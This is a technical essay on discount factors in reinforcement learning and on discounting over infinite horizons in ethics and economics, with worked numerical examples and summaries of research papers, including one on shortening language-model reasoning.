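# Discounting over infinite horizons in reinforcement learning, and the discount rate as an ethical choice

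## What does a discount factor do to an agent's choices?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Rewards are numbers that the agent receives after its actions, and the designer chooses them so that the behaviour they want earns a high total. A cleaning robot, for instance, might get a point for every can it collects and a penalty for every collision. Many actions have consequences much later, so the agent needs a way to add up rewards from different times. The usual way is to multiply each reward by a power of a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma). A reward one step away then counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on.

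Economists and moral philosophers face a similar discounting problem when they compare benefits to people alive now with benefits to people who will live in a century. They argue largely about whether anyone has the right to count the later benefits for less. Engineers more often treat the discount factor γ as a setting to adjust until the agent learns well. The arithmetic is the same in both fields, and changing the discount factor can completely change a decision.

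### States, policies and returns

The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards for these transitions. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards from now on, discounted or not. A value function gives the average return from each state under a given policy, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

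In episodic tasks, such as playing a game of chess or getting a robot out of a maze, each attempt ends and the next starts afresh. A plain sum of rewards usually works for these tasks. It does not work for continuing tasks, such as regulating the temperature of a chemical plant, which are modelled as going on forever. One point per step adds up to infinity, and so does two points per step, so the total cannot rank the better plan above the worse.

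The same physical problem can be treated as episodic or continuing. Suppose a motorised cart has to keep a pole balanced upright. A designer can treat each attempt as an episode and give a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, or treat all the attempts as one unending run and give only a penalty of 1 at each fall. In the second version, discounting gives the agent a reason to delay a fall, because a fall K steps away lowers the return by only γ^K. Without discounting, a late fall would lower the return by as much as an early one.

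Written out, the discounted return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. If γ is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. For anything in between, and with no reward larger than 1, the return can never exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 1/(1−γ). A caution about words: some textbooks call γ itself the "discount rate". Economists use that phrase for the rate at which weight falls with time, and the two run in opposite directions. A factor of 0.99 a year is a rate of about 1% a year, and a factor closer to 1 means a lower rate.

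The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead an agent effectively looks (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019, *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*). This number is called the agent's effective horizon, and rewards much further off have little influence on what the agent does.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
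|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically none (about 10⁻⁴⁶) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The effective horizon is not a sharp cutoff, since a reward exactly that far away keeps about 37% of its weight, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that hold all but a share ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, ignoring only the last 1% of the weight requires looking 459 steps ahead instead of 100.

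The horizon also grows unevenly with γ. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the horizon from 2 steps to 10, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. *Gamma-Nets* (2019), which describes a method for predicting returns under many discount factors at once, notes that the γ scale squeezes long timescales together and spreads short ones apart. Differences in the third and fourth decimal places therefore matter when comparing agents by their discount factors.

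### Staying put or walking on

*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives a small example in which the discount factor's effect on an agent's choices is easy to calculate. The agent can stay where it is and earn a small reward, ε, at every step, or it can travel for H steps without reward to a place where it earns 1 at every step.

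If the agent stays for ever, its return is ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1−γ). If it walks, it collects nothing for H steps and then 1 at every step, so the stream of ones starts with weight γ^H and the return is γ^H/(1−γ). Both expressions have the same denominator, which cancels. The agent stays exactly when

ε > γ^H.

Staying for n steps and then leaving cannot earn a higher return than the better of the two plans above. Its return is a weighted average of their returns, with weight 1−γ^n on staying and γ^n on walking, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the values it averages. An agent that finds it best to stay today faces the same comparison from the same spot tomorrow, so it stays again and never leaves.

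If the nearby reward is 0.05 a step and the walk takes 500 steps, then at γ = 0.99 staying is worth 5 and walking about 0.66, so the agent stays. At γ = 0.999, staying is worth 50 and walking about 606, so it walks. The agent's choice switches where γ^500 = 0.05, at a γ of about 0.994.

Without discounting, the walker falls 25 units behind on the way but is ahead from step 527 onwards, 27 steps after arriving. After a million steps it has collected 999,500 units, against 50,000 for the agent that stayed. The agent with γ = 0.99 can predict all of these rewards perfectly and still decline to move, because the rewards at the end of the walk carry almost no weight in the sum it maximises.

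Solving the inequality for distance shows how far a given agent will go. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.05 per step at home, it will walk up to 298 steps to the better place, about three times its effective horizon of 100 steps. It goes that far because the reward there is twenty times as large, which makes up for the heavy discounting. Under the stricter definition with ε = 0.05, the horizon is 299 steps, the shortest distance at which the agent stays at home.

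*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a shorter fork in which one branch pays 10 at once and the other pays 200 after four steps. The ratio of the two prizes is again 0.05, but the agent now switches to the larger prize at a γ of about 0.47. A γ of 0.5 is therefore high enough for this fork, while 0.99 is too low for the longer one, so whether an agent acts short-sightedly depends on the length of the delay as well as on γ.

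In their other example, the left branch again gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50. Its value is 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent goes left because the later 50 is heavily discounted. Within the range, it goes right because the loss comes one step after the gain and is discounted enough to leave a net value above 10. Above the range, it goes left again because the loss is discounted too little. Raising γ can therefore reverse a choice twice when later steps bring both benefit and harm, rather than only shifting the agent from small early rewards to large late ones.

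Denis uses the walking example to ask what people mean when they call a discount factor "myopic". Researchers readily apply the word to γ = 0, yet an agent with γ = 0 acts optimally by the standard of γ = 0, so the criticism must come from some other standard. Denis proposes calling a discount factor myopic if it lies below the point from which one policy is best for every higher γ short of 1, a condition known as Blackwell optimality. In the walking example, every γ below 0.994 is myopic in this sense. With a walk of 5,000 steps, the boundary rises to about 0.9994, and a designer who picks γ by habit (Denis notes that values around 0.9 are common) will choose a value below it. Close to the boundary, the two plans also have similar values (8.33 and 8.22 at γ = 0.994), so an algorithm that only approximates values may not be able to tell them apart.

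### A goal the agent never reaches

Discounting can cause trouble even when the goal is close. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a discounting agent never reaches a goal five steps away. The paper uses costs instead of rewards, which makes no difference to the mathematics because minimising a sum of costs is the same as maximising a sum of negative rewards.

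An agent starts at position 0 in a row of six positions numbered 0 to 5, and its goal is position 5. At each step it moves one place left or right, except that moving left from position 0 leaves it where it is. The penalty for a move is one more than the number of the position it starts from, so the five moves to the goal have penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, an undiscounted total of 15. The agent then stops and receives no further penalties. If it instead keeps moving left from position 0 forever, it receives a penalty of 1 at each step. Without discounting, these penalties add up to infinity, so an undiscounted planner goes to the goal.

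Discounting reduces the infinite cost of staying at position 0 forever to 1/(1−γ). It reduces the cost of reaching the goal by less, to 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. At γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 and reaching the goal costs about 11.4, so the optimal policy is to stay. At γ = 0.95, staying costs 20 and reaching the goal costs about 13.1, so the agent heads for the goal. The optimal policy changes at a γ of about 0.916.

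The agent fails to reach the goal because discounting caps the cost of never finishing, and in this problem the cap is lower than the cost of finishing. Distance is not the cause, since an agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of ten steps, twice the distance to the goal. Georgiev and colleagues prove more generally that whenever an agent can reach a goal but can also go round in a loop, there are some costs and some discount factor for which the optimal discounted policy misses the goal. The proof shows that bad combinations exist, but not how often designers run into them. Georgiev and colleagues grant that a careful choice of discount factor could avoid the danger, but they still recommend that robot builders count real costs such as time or energy and let the task end at the goal, so that no discount factor is necessary.

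### The length of a step

The horizons so far are measured in steps, and a step can last any length of time, so we need the step length as well as the discount factor to know how quickly an agent discounts the future in real time. If each step is a year, a factor of 0.99 means that a reward a year away keeps 99% of its weight. If each step is a day, the same factor applies 365 times and the reward keeps about 2.6%. If each step is a second, a reward only a minute away keeps about 55%.

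If γ is the discount factor for one unit of time and a step lasts δ units, the factor for one step should be γ^δ. A yearly factor of 0.99 becomes a daily factor of about 0.99997, and both give an effective horizon of roughly a century. Tallec and colleagues set out this conversion for agents that act in the physical world or in simulations of it, where the designer has to decide how many times a second the agent observes and acts. They also multiply each reward by the length of the step, so that acting more often does not inflate the total.

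Changing the length of a time step without adjusting γ changes the agent's aims, even if nobody meant to change them. A robot that acts 10 times a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of about 100 steps, or 10 seconds. If an engineer speeds the controller up to 50 actions a second and leaves γ alone, the horizon is still about 100 steps, but that is now only 2 seconds. Keeping the 10-second horizon would require raising γ to about 0.998. If γ stays fixed as steps get shorter, the horizon in real time approaches zero.

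*Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023) reports tests on a robot reaching task with 16-millisecond steps, where a discount factor of about 0.851 worked best. That is an effective horizon of under 7 steps, or about a tenth of a second. The researchers then changed the step length and either left γ at 0.851 or rescaled it by the formula, which preserves the agent's objective in real time. Both approaches did much better than the customary 0.99. Rescaling did better than leaving γ alone when the steps were shortened, but worse when they were lengthened. The best setting for a learning algorithm evidently depends on more than preserving the objective.

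Sometimes the steps differ in length. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes a controller for a group of lifts, with a varying number of small time units between decisions. The paper tests two discounting rules. The first applies the discount factor at every time unit, so if N units pass before the next decision, everything after it is multiplied by γ^N. The second applies γ once per decision, however long the wait. With γ = 0.99, an action that ties up the system for 60 units reduces the weight of everything that follows to 55% under the first rule and 99% under the second. The second rule therefore penalises slow actions less, and a reader cannot tell from the value of γ alone which rule was used.

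### Discounting money and discounting welfare

The meaning of a discount factor depends on what it is applied to, as well as on the step length. Discounting money is usually uncontroversial. At 3% interest, £97.09 in the bank today becomes £100 in a year, so someone can prefer £97.09 now to a promise of £100 next year without thinking that next year matters less. Future money may also be worth less because the promise may fail, or because the recipient may be richer by then and benefit less from an extra pound. Someone can accept all these reasons and still hold that a person's wellbeing next year counts as much as the same wellbeing today.

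Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later, apart from any discounting for risk or growing wealth. A person with a pure time preference of 1% a year regards a headache next year as about 1% less bad than an equally certain and equally painful headache today. This compounds, so a headache 500 years from now gets a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, the same figure that made the 500-step walk not worthwhile for the agent. At that weight, one headache today outweighs 150 headaches in 500 years.

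In reinforcement learning, γ multiplies the reward itself, and what the reward represents varies with the application. If it is a firm's profit, γ may only reflect an interest rate. If it measures how well people's lives are going, γ has the same mathematical form as pure time preference, whatever the designer's reason for including it. Denis compares discounting to human impatience, using the example of a child who eats sweets before bed. With γ = 0, the child is right to eat them, and the parent is asking the child to use a higher γ. The comparison is limited because the child who eats the sweets also sleeps badly, whereas over 500 years the people who discount are different from those whose welfare they discount.

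Researchers often seem to attach no such meaning to γ. In one set of trials, Samiei and colleagues had agents gather 40 items on a grid, scored them on the undiscounted total they collected, and looked for the discount factor that gave the best score. It was 0.938 when the items were close together and 0.969 when they were more scattered. The higher value doesn't mean that the future is worth more on the second grid. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that in continuing tasks the real objective is the average reward per step, and any γ is a tuning parameter of the algorithm.

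On that view, the agent that stayed at home for 0.05 a step has failed badly, since it earned only a twentieth of the reward it could have had. But if its designer chose γ = 0.99 to express how much later rewards matter, the agent has done what it should. It behaves identically in both cases, so we can't tell from watching it whether γ is part of the solution method or part of the goal.

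## Why do designers discount at all?

We cannot tell from an agent's behaviour whether γ is part of its method or part of its goal, so we have to look at the designer's reasons. Denis remarks that researchers typically don't explain the γ they use. Some reasons in the literature are mathematical, such as keeping sums finite and helping algorithms converge. Others are statistical, since an agent with little data may find a better policy by looking less far ahead. The rest are claims about the world or about value, for instance that the process may end at any moment or that later rewards are worth less.

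### Finite sums and shrinking errors

If each reward is at most R, the discounted return is at most R/(1−γ). Every policy therefore has a finite value, and the agent can compare any two.

Discounting also helps an algorithm find the values. Many algorithms start from a guess at the value of each state and improve it repeatedly with the Bellman update, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. For each state s, the algorithm scores every action a by adding its immediate reward to γ times the average guessed value of the states it may lead to. The highest score becomes the new guess:

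new V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, and p is the probability of moving to state s′.

To see why errors shrink, suppose two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in any state. For a given state and action, both updates add the same reward, so the reward doesn't affect the gap. Both updates also average over the next states with the same probabilities, so the averages differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces this to γd. Picking the best action cannot widen the gap, because if every action's score under V is within γd of its score under W, the highest score under V is also within γd of the highest score under W.

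Now let W be the true optimal values, which the update leaves unchanged. Each update cuts the largest error in V to at most γ times its previous size, so k updates cut it to at most γ^k times its original size. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list this property among the main attractions of discounting, because it guarantees the algorithm converges to the one correct answer from any starting guess. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes at most 44 updates at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999.

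Without discounting, the guarantee fails. If every guess is 5 units too high, an update with γ = 1 makes every action's score 5 units too high, so the error never shrinks. Undiscounted methods can avoid this, but Dewanto and Gallagher point out that these methods require more knowledge or assumptions about the problem, such as whether the agent always ends up circulating among the same states. Discounted methods work whether or not it does.

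These are good reasons for using some γ below 1, but not for choosing a particular value. A γ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.999999 both give finite sums and a contraction, yet they can lead to opposite decisions. If only speed of convergence mattered, the best choice would be γ = 0, where a single update finds the exact answer because the agent ignores everything after the next reward. The contraction argument therefore does not justify giving a reward 500 steps away 0.66% of the weight of a reward now, as γ = 0.99 does.

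### Learning from limited data

The argument so far assumes that the algorithm knows the true probabilities. A learning agent usually has to estimate them from experience, and a plan that looks far ahead relies on many uncertain estimates. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that planning over a shorter horizon can then produce a better policy, even when the policy is judged over the longer one.

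Their analysis uses two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the goal and determines how well a policy scores. The guidance discount factor, γ, is the one the planner uses when it computes a policy from its estimated model. For non-negative rewards of at most R, they prove that with probability at least 1−δ the planner's loss, compared with the best possible policy, is no more than

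(γ_eval − γ)·R / [(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)] + [2R/(1−γ)²] · √( ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / 2n )

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and n the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at this γ under some transition probabilities, given the known rewards.

The first term is the loss from short-sightedness. It is zero when γ equals γ_eval and grows as γ falls. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it shrinks as γ falls, partly because N shrinks. At γ = 0, the only policy that can be optimal (barring ties) is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be optimal, so a bad one is more likely to look good by chance in the data. More data reduces the second term but not the first, so the best guidance factor rises as data accumulates.

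The bound is much more useful for showing these directions than for predicting the size of a loss. With γ_eval = 0.99 and R = 1, no policy can lose more than 100, but at γ = 0.9 the bound's first term alone is 90. Even with only ten states and two actions, the agent would need more than 1,300 samples of every action in every state to bring the whole bound below 100 at 95% confidence.

The experiments give better evidence that the effect is real. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of that size and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of ten steps each. With γ_eval at 0.99, the best guidance factor was on average well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose with more data. A fixed value of 0.3 did relatively badly when data was plentiful, as did 0.99 when it was scarce. Choosing γ by cross-validation, testing each candidate on data held back from the planner,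 came close to the best fixed value at each sample size.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, later explained part of this effect in more familiar statistical terms. Regularisation means adding a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise, often by pulling its estimates towards zero. They studied temporal-difference learning, in which the agent moves from state s to state s′, receives a reward r, and adjusts its value estimate V(s) in proportion to

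r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose that the goal has a discount factor of 0.99 but the algorithm uses 0.9. Multiplying the expression by 1.1, and making the learning rate smaller by the same factor to compensate, gives

1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − 1.1V(s) = [1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s)] − 0.1V(s).

The bracket is the ordinary adjustment for γ = 0.99 with rewards 10% larger. The extra −0.1V(s) pulls the estimate towards zero, exactly as a penalty of 0.05V(s)² would. For this kind of algorithm, lowering γ is therefore the same as keeping the goal's γ, scaling up the rewards and penalising large value estimates.

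The equivalence between lowering γ and adding a regularisation penalty also suggests that a low γ will help less when data covers the states unevenly. The penalty applies only in states the agent visits, so states with little data get little regularisation and states with no data get none. In tests on random 4×4 grids, Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helped most when data was scarce and covered the states evenly. A standard penalty on the size of the model's parameters did about as well there. On simulated robots, sometimes one method gave the larger gain and sometimes the other.

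*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) also finds support for shorter planning horizons, especially when the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment.

Unlike the mathematical reasons, the statistical ones favour a particular γ, but its value depends on how much data the agent has. If an engineer collects ten times as much data, the best guidance factor will probably rise, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much later rewards matter. If another penalty has the same effect, the designer doesn't need to change γ at all.

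### A constant chance of ending

Some discount factors describe a real feature of the world. Suppose that after each step the process continues with probability γ, whatever the agent does, and otherwise stops for good. The agent certainly receives the next reward, R₁. It receives R₂ only if the process continues once, which has probability γ, and R₃ only if it continues twice, which has probability γ². The expected plain sum of rewards is therefore

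R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

This is the discounted return from an endless process. If the rewards are random, the same result holds with each reward replaced by its average, since the stopping time does not depend on the rewards. The expected number of rewards before the process stops is 1/(1−γ), so the effective horizon equals the process's average lifetime.

If the agent that stayed at home for 0.05 a step has a 1% chance of breaking down after every step, it has only a 0.66% chance of surviving the 500-step walk. Its expected total reward is 5 if it stays and about 0.66 if it walks, so it should stay, even though it gives full weight to every reward it receives.

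*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same link as γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the process ends. This requires the hazard rate to be known and constant. If it is uncertain, the discount curve has a different shape.

Pure time preference uses the same formula for a different reason. If engineers halve the robot's breakdown risk from 1% to 0.5% a step, its average lifetime doubles to 200 steps, and a γ based on survival should rise from 0.99 to 0.995. A γ based on pure time preference should stay the same, because the repair doesn't change how much less a reward is worth simply for coming later. The distinction also matters in public policy, where some economists discount for the risk of human extinction but reject pure time preference.

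Designers can also count the same risk twice. If a simulator already has a 1% chance of ending the run at each step, and the designer also sets γ = 0.99 to represent that chance, the combined discount factor is 0.9801 and the effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about 50.

A single γ is also a poor model of risk when the agent's actions affect the risk, as Dewanto and Gallagher warn. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 for reaching a charging point. It can cross a wet floor in 10 steps, with a 5% chance of breaking down at each, or go round in 30 steps, with a 0.1% chance at each. Its chance of arriving is 60% by the short route and 97% by the long one. An agent with a uniform γ of 0.99 and no other model of breakdowns values the short route at 0.90 and the long one at 0.74, so it crosses the wet floor. The designer can avoid this by adding a "broken down" state with no further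 rewards and including the risk of breakdown in the transition probabilities.

### Inherent and artificial discounting

Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting inherent when γ is part of the environment's description, and artificial when a designer adds it as part of the solution method. They recognise two sources of inherent discounting. One is random termination, such as an engine failure or someone shutting a robot down. The other is the time value of rewards, which they take to include inflation, interest, the risk that a business fails, and people's preference for having things sooner.

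These items differ more than the shared label suggests. A designer can look up an interest rate or estimate a failure rate from records. A preference for sooner over later belongs to whoever holds it rather than to the environment, and other people may object to it. It still differs from artificial discounting, because faster computers and more data would give nobody a reason to drop it.

With artificial discounting, the designer has to guess a discount factor that works. In a small navigation task that Dewanto and Gallagher tested, factors below about 0.83 led to worse long-run policies, while factors far above it slowed learning. The threshold varied between environments, even within the same family of tasks, and it is hard to calculate even for someone who knows all the probabilities and rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run an inferior policy forever because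 somebody chose the wrong objective. The answer depends on what the rewards stand for, since the loss could be a slightly slower route through a maze or worse care for patients.

### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Language model training gives a current example of a discount with a practical purpose. When a model learns to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, an automatic checker typically gives each final answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The sum of rewards is finite without discounting, and developers often set γ to 1. A correct answer then earns the same reward after 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning as after 200, although the longer answer takes more time and computing power. Discounting the reward for each token would favor the shorter answer.

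Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to shorten a language model's reasoning. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, excluding the final answer. They did not discount the separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers. They also limited how much the model could change at once, since it might otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

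Their theory predicts that with γ close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises the chance of a correct answer and only then minimises length. How close γ must be depends on the problem. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with 400 reasoning tokens, and another is right 85% of the time with 200. At γ = 0.9999 the more accurate policy has the higher value (0.865 against 0.833), but at γ = 0.999 the shorter one does (0.696 against 0.603). A factor of 0.999 is therefore too low to favour accuracy here, though it would be far-sighted in many robot tasks.

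The results mostly fit the prediction:

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
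| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 37% shorter in these tests, with little change in accuracy in most of them. The apparent gain on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, amounts to fewer than two extra problems solved per attempt at the set. Ayoub and colleagues chose γ separately for each model and dataset, and reported the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched undiscounted accuracy in training. The results therefore show what careful tuning can achieve rather than what an arbitrary γ would do. On a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened responses but could reduce accuracy. All the tests were in mathematics, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works for other subjects or for much larger models.

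Here designers use γ to account for computation and waiting time, not to give a person's later welfare less weight. Ayoub and colleagues describe it as similar to a small penalty per token, but the match is imperfect. A wrong answer earns nothing for correctness whatever its length, so discounting does not penalize a wrong answer for being long, even though it uses as much computing power as a correct answer of the same length.

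### The discount in training and the discount in the goal

Each of these reasons falls on one side of the distinction that Jiang and colleagues draw between guidance and evaluation. A reason concerns training if unlimited computing power and data would remove it; otherwise, it concerns the goal.

| Reason for discounting | What determines γ | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence of the algorithm | Computing time | γ in training |
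| Limited data | Amount and coverage of the data | γ in training |
| Keeping an endless sum finite | Nothing beyond γ < 1 | Some rule for endless rewards, but no particular γ |
| Constant chance of ending | The failure rate | γ in the goal, unless the model already includes failures |
| Interest on money | The interest rate | γ in the goal, if the rewards are money |
| Cost of waiting or computing | The price of delay | γ in the goal, as an approximation |
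| Pure time preference | A judgement about value | γ in the goal, if the judgement is right |

Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers usually follow this division when they evaluate a trained agent, judging it by its average undiscounted return over the last runs, whatever γ it learned with. Amit and colleagues did the same with their simulated robots. A designer who does this can train with a low γ and check whether it has harmed the result.

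The check works only if the test runs long enough. In a test of 200 steps, the short-sighted agent, which stays at home for 0.05 a step, collects 10 units, and the agent that sets out on the 500-step walk collects none. The walker does not have the higher total until step 527, so any shorter test would favour the short-sighted agent even without a discount factor.

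## What goes wrong when an endless future is added up without discounting?

Without discounting, the obvious rule is to add up all rewards at equal weight. This works well for any finite number of steps, but over an endless future the sum can be undefined, or the same for plans that are clearly unequal. It can also make it worthwhile, every year, to wait one more year, so that the wait never ends. Under this rule, even the smallest chance of an endless good future outweighs any finite benefit.

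### Infinite totals and missing totals

A plan that gives a reward of 1 every year for ever and a plan that gives 2 both have infinite totals, so the plain sum ranks them equally, even though the gap between their running totals keeps growing. A plan that gives 1 every thousand years and a plan that loses a million units at the start and then gives 1 every year also have infinite totals. An agent that maximises the plain sum therefore has no reason to prefer any of these plans to another. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) traces the problem to the standard theory of sums, which uses a number system with only one positive infinite value.

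Other plans have no total. If a plan earns 1 and loses 1 in alternate years, its running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. In Ord's example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the running total goes 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and swings more and more widely. The standard theory gives this series no sum, finite or infinite, so an agent that relies on sums cannot even compare the plan with doing nothing.

When gains and losses are mixed, the answer can also depend on how we group them. In *Infinite Utility*, Jonsson (2021) adapts an example from the philosophical literature in which one person is born each year and lives for two years, the first bad and the second good. The first person's welfare is −2 and then 4, the second person's is −8 and then 16, the third person's is −32 and then 64, and so on. If we add up each life first, the lifetime totals are 2, 8, 32 and so on, and their sum is plus infinity.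 If we add up each year first, the second year contains the first person's 4 and the second person's −8, for a total of −4. The yearly totals are −2, −4, −16, −64 and so on, and their sum is minus infinity.

From the third year on, each yearly total is four times the one before, so discounting makes the sum finite only if γ is below 0.25. Discounting guarantees a finite sum when rewards are bounded, but the rewards in this example are unbounded.

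### A fund that is always worth holding

Even if every plan has a finite value, there may be no best plan. Imagine a fund that its owner can cash only once, and that pays 2 − 1/t if cashed in year t. The last column of the table multiplies each payment by 0.8 for every year after the first.

| Year of cashing | Payment | Value at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
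| 4 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

If the payment from cashing a fund grows every year, approaching 2 without reaching it, then without discounting the owner always does better by waiting another year. No year is therefore the best one to cash the fund. But an owner who always waits never cashes it and gets nothing.

An owner who accepts a nearly best plan can avoid waiting forever. Cashing the fund in year 100 pays 1.99, and no other plan can beat that by as much as 0.01. The owner still has to decide how close to 2 is close enough, and adding up the rewards doesn't settle that.

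With discounting, there is a best year. It is the second year when γ = 0.8, the seventh when γ = 0.99, and the twenty-third when γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the best year gets later without limit.

The fund has no best plan because its payment is different every year. To describe this, a Markov decision process has to include the year in the state, so it has infinitely many states. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. Ten states and two actions, for instance, allow 1,024 of them. If the agent maximises discounted reward or the long-run average reward per step, one of these policies is always at least as good as every other policy, including those that change over time, so the agent can choose from a finite list, which must have a best policy.

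Without discounting, some criteria leave even a very small problem with no best plan. Suppose an agent looks for the plan whose running total eventually stays at least as high as any other's, and it has only two plans to choose from. One gives a reward of 0.5 once and then nothing, and the other alternates between gaining 1 and losing 1. The first total stays at 0.5 while the second alternates between 1 and 0, so neither plan stays ahead.

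Discounting can also rank as best a plan that looks bad in the long run. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives the example of a society that depends on a forest. It can cut sustainably, which gives every generation a welfare of 0.25. Or n generations can hold back and live at 0.1, after which the next n cut as much as they can and live at 1. The forest is then gone, and every later generation has a welfare of 0.

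Among the plans that destroy the forest, the undiscounted total is 1.1n, so a longer delay is always better and there is no best one. With discounting there is a best delay. If we scale the weights so that they add up to 1 and write q for γ^n, the destructive plan is worth

0.1(1 − q) + q(1 − q).

This is highest when q is 0.45, where it equals 0.3025, more than the 0.25 from preserving the forest. At γ = 0.99, the best plan is to hold back for 79 generations and then cut for 79, leaving nothing from the 159th generation on. At γ = 0.999, both periods last 798 generations. However close γ is to 1, the society eventually destroys the forest, and a higher γ only delays this.

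### Tiny chances of an endless future

When outcomes are uncertain, agents usually multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose an agent must choose between a million units of value for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of 1 unit a year forever. Without discounting, the endless stream has infinite value, and a billionth of infinity is still infinity. The agent therefore takes the gamble, and would still take it if the certain benefit were a trillion units or the chance were a billion times smaller.

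The agent can't tell good long shots from bad ones, so its problem is more than an excessive taste for long shots. Ord points out that a 50% chance of a gamble with infinite expected value has the same expected value as the gamble itself. By the same arithmetic, the agent has no reason to prefer a guaranteed endless good future to a one-in-a-billion chance of it. If every action has some tiny chance of leading to such a future, all the actions tie. If every action also has a tiny chance of leading to an endless bad future, each action's expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

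With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of 1s is worth only 100, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth a ten-millionth of a unit. Ord objects to using discounting to control such infinite gambles, because it also changes how we rank finite options. For example, a factor of 0.99 a year makes a headache in 500 years count for almost nothing. Ord also considers this use of discounting premature, since mathematicians can extend the number system to give different infinite sums different values.

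### Equal treatment against improvement

These failures all concern sums, so a rule that doesn't add might avoid them while still treating all times equally. Economists have studied this question for rules of every kind. They represent a possible future as a utility stream, with one welfare level for each generation, and ask which conditions a ranking of streams can satisfy together.

Under the strong Pareto principle, one stream of welfare levels is better than another if it is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. Anonymity requires that reordering the welfare levels in a stream leaves its value unchanged. Full anonymity applies this requirement to every reordering, including those that move infinitely many generations.

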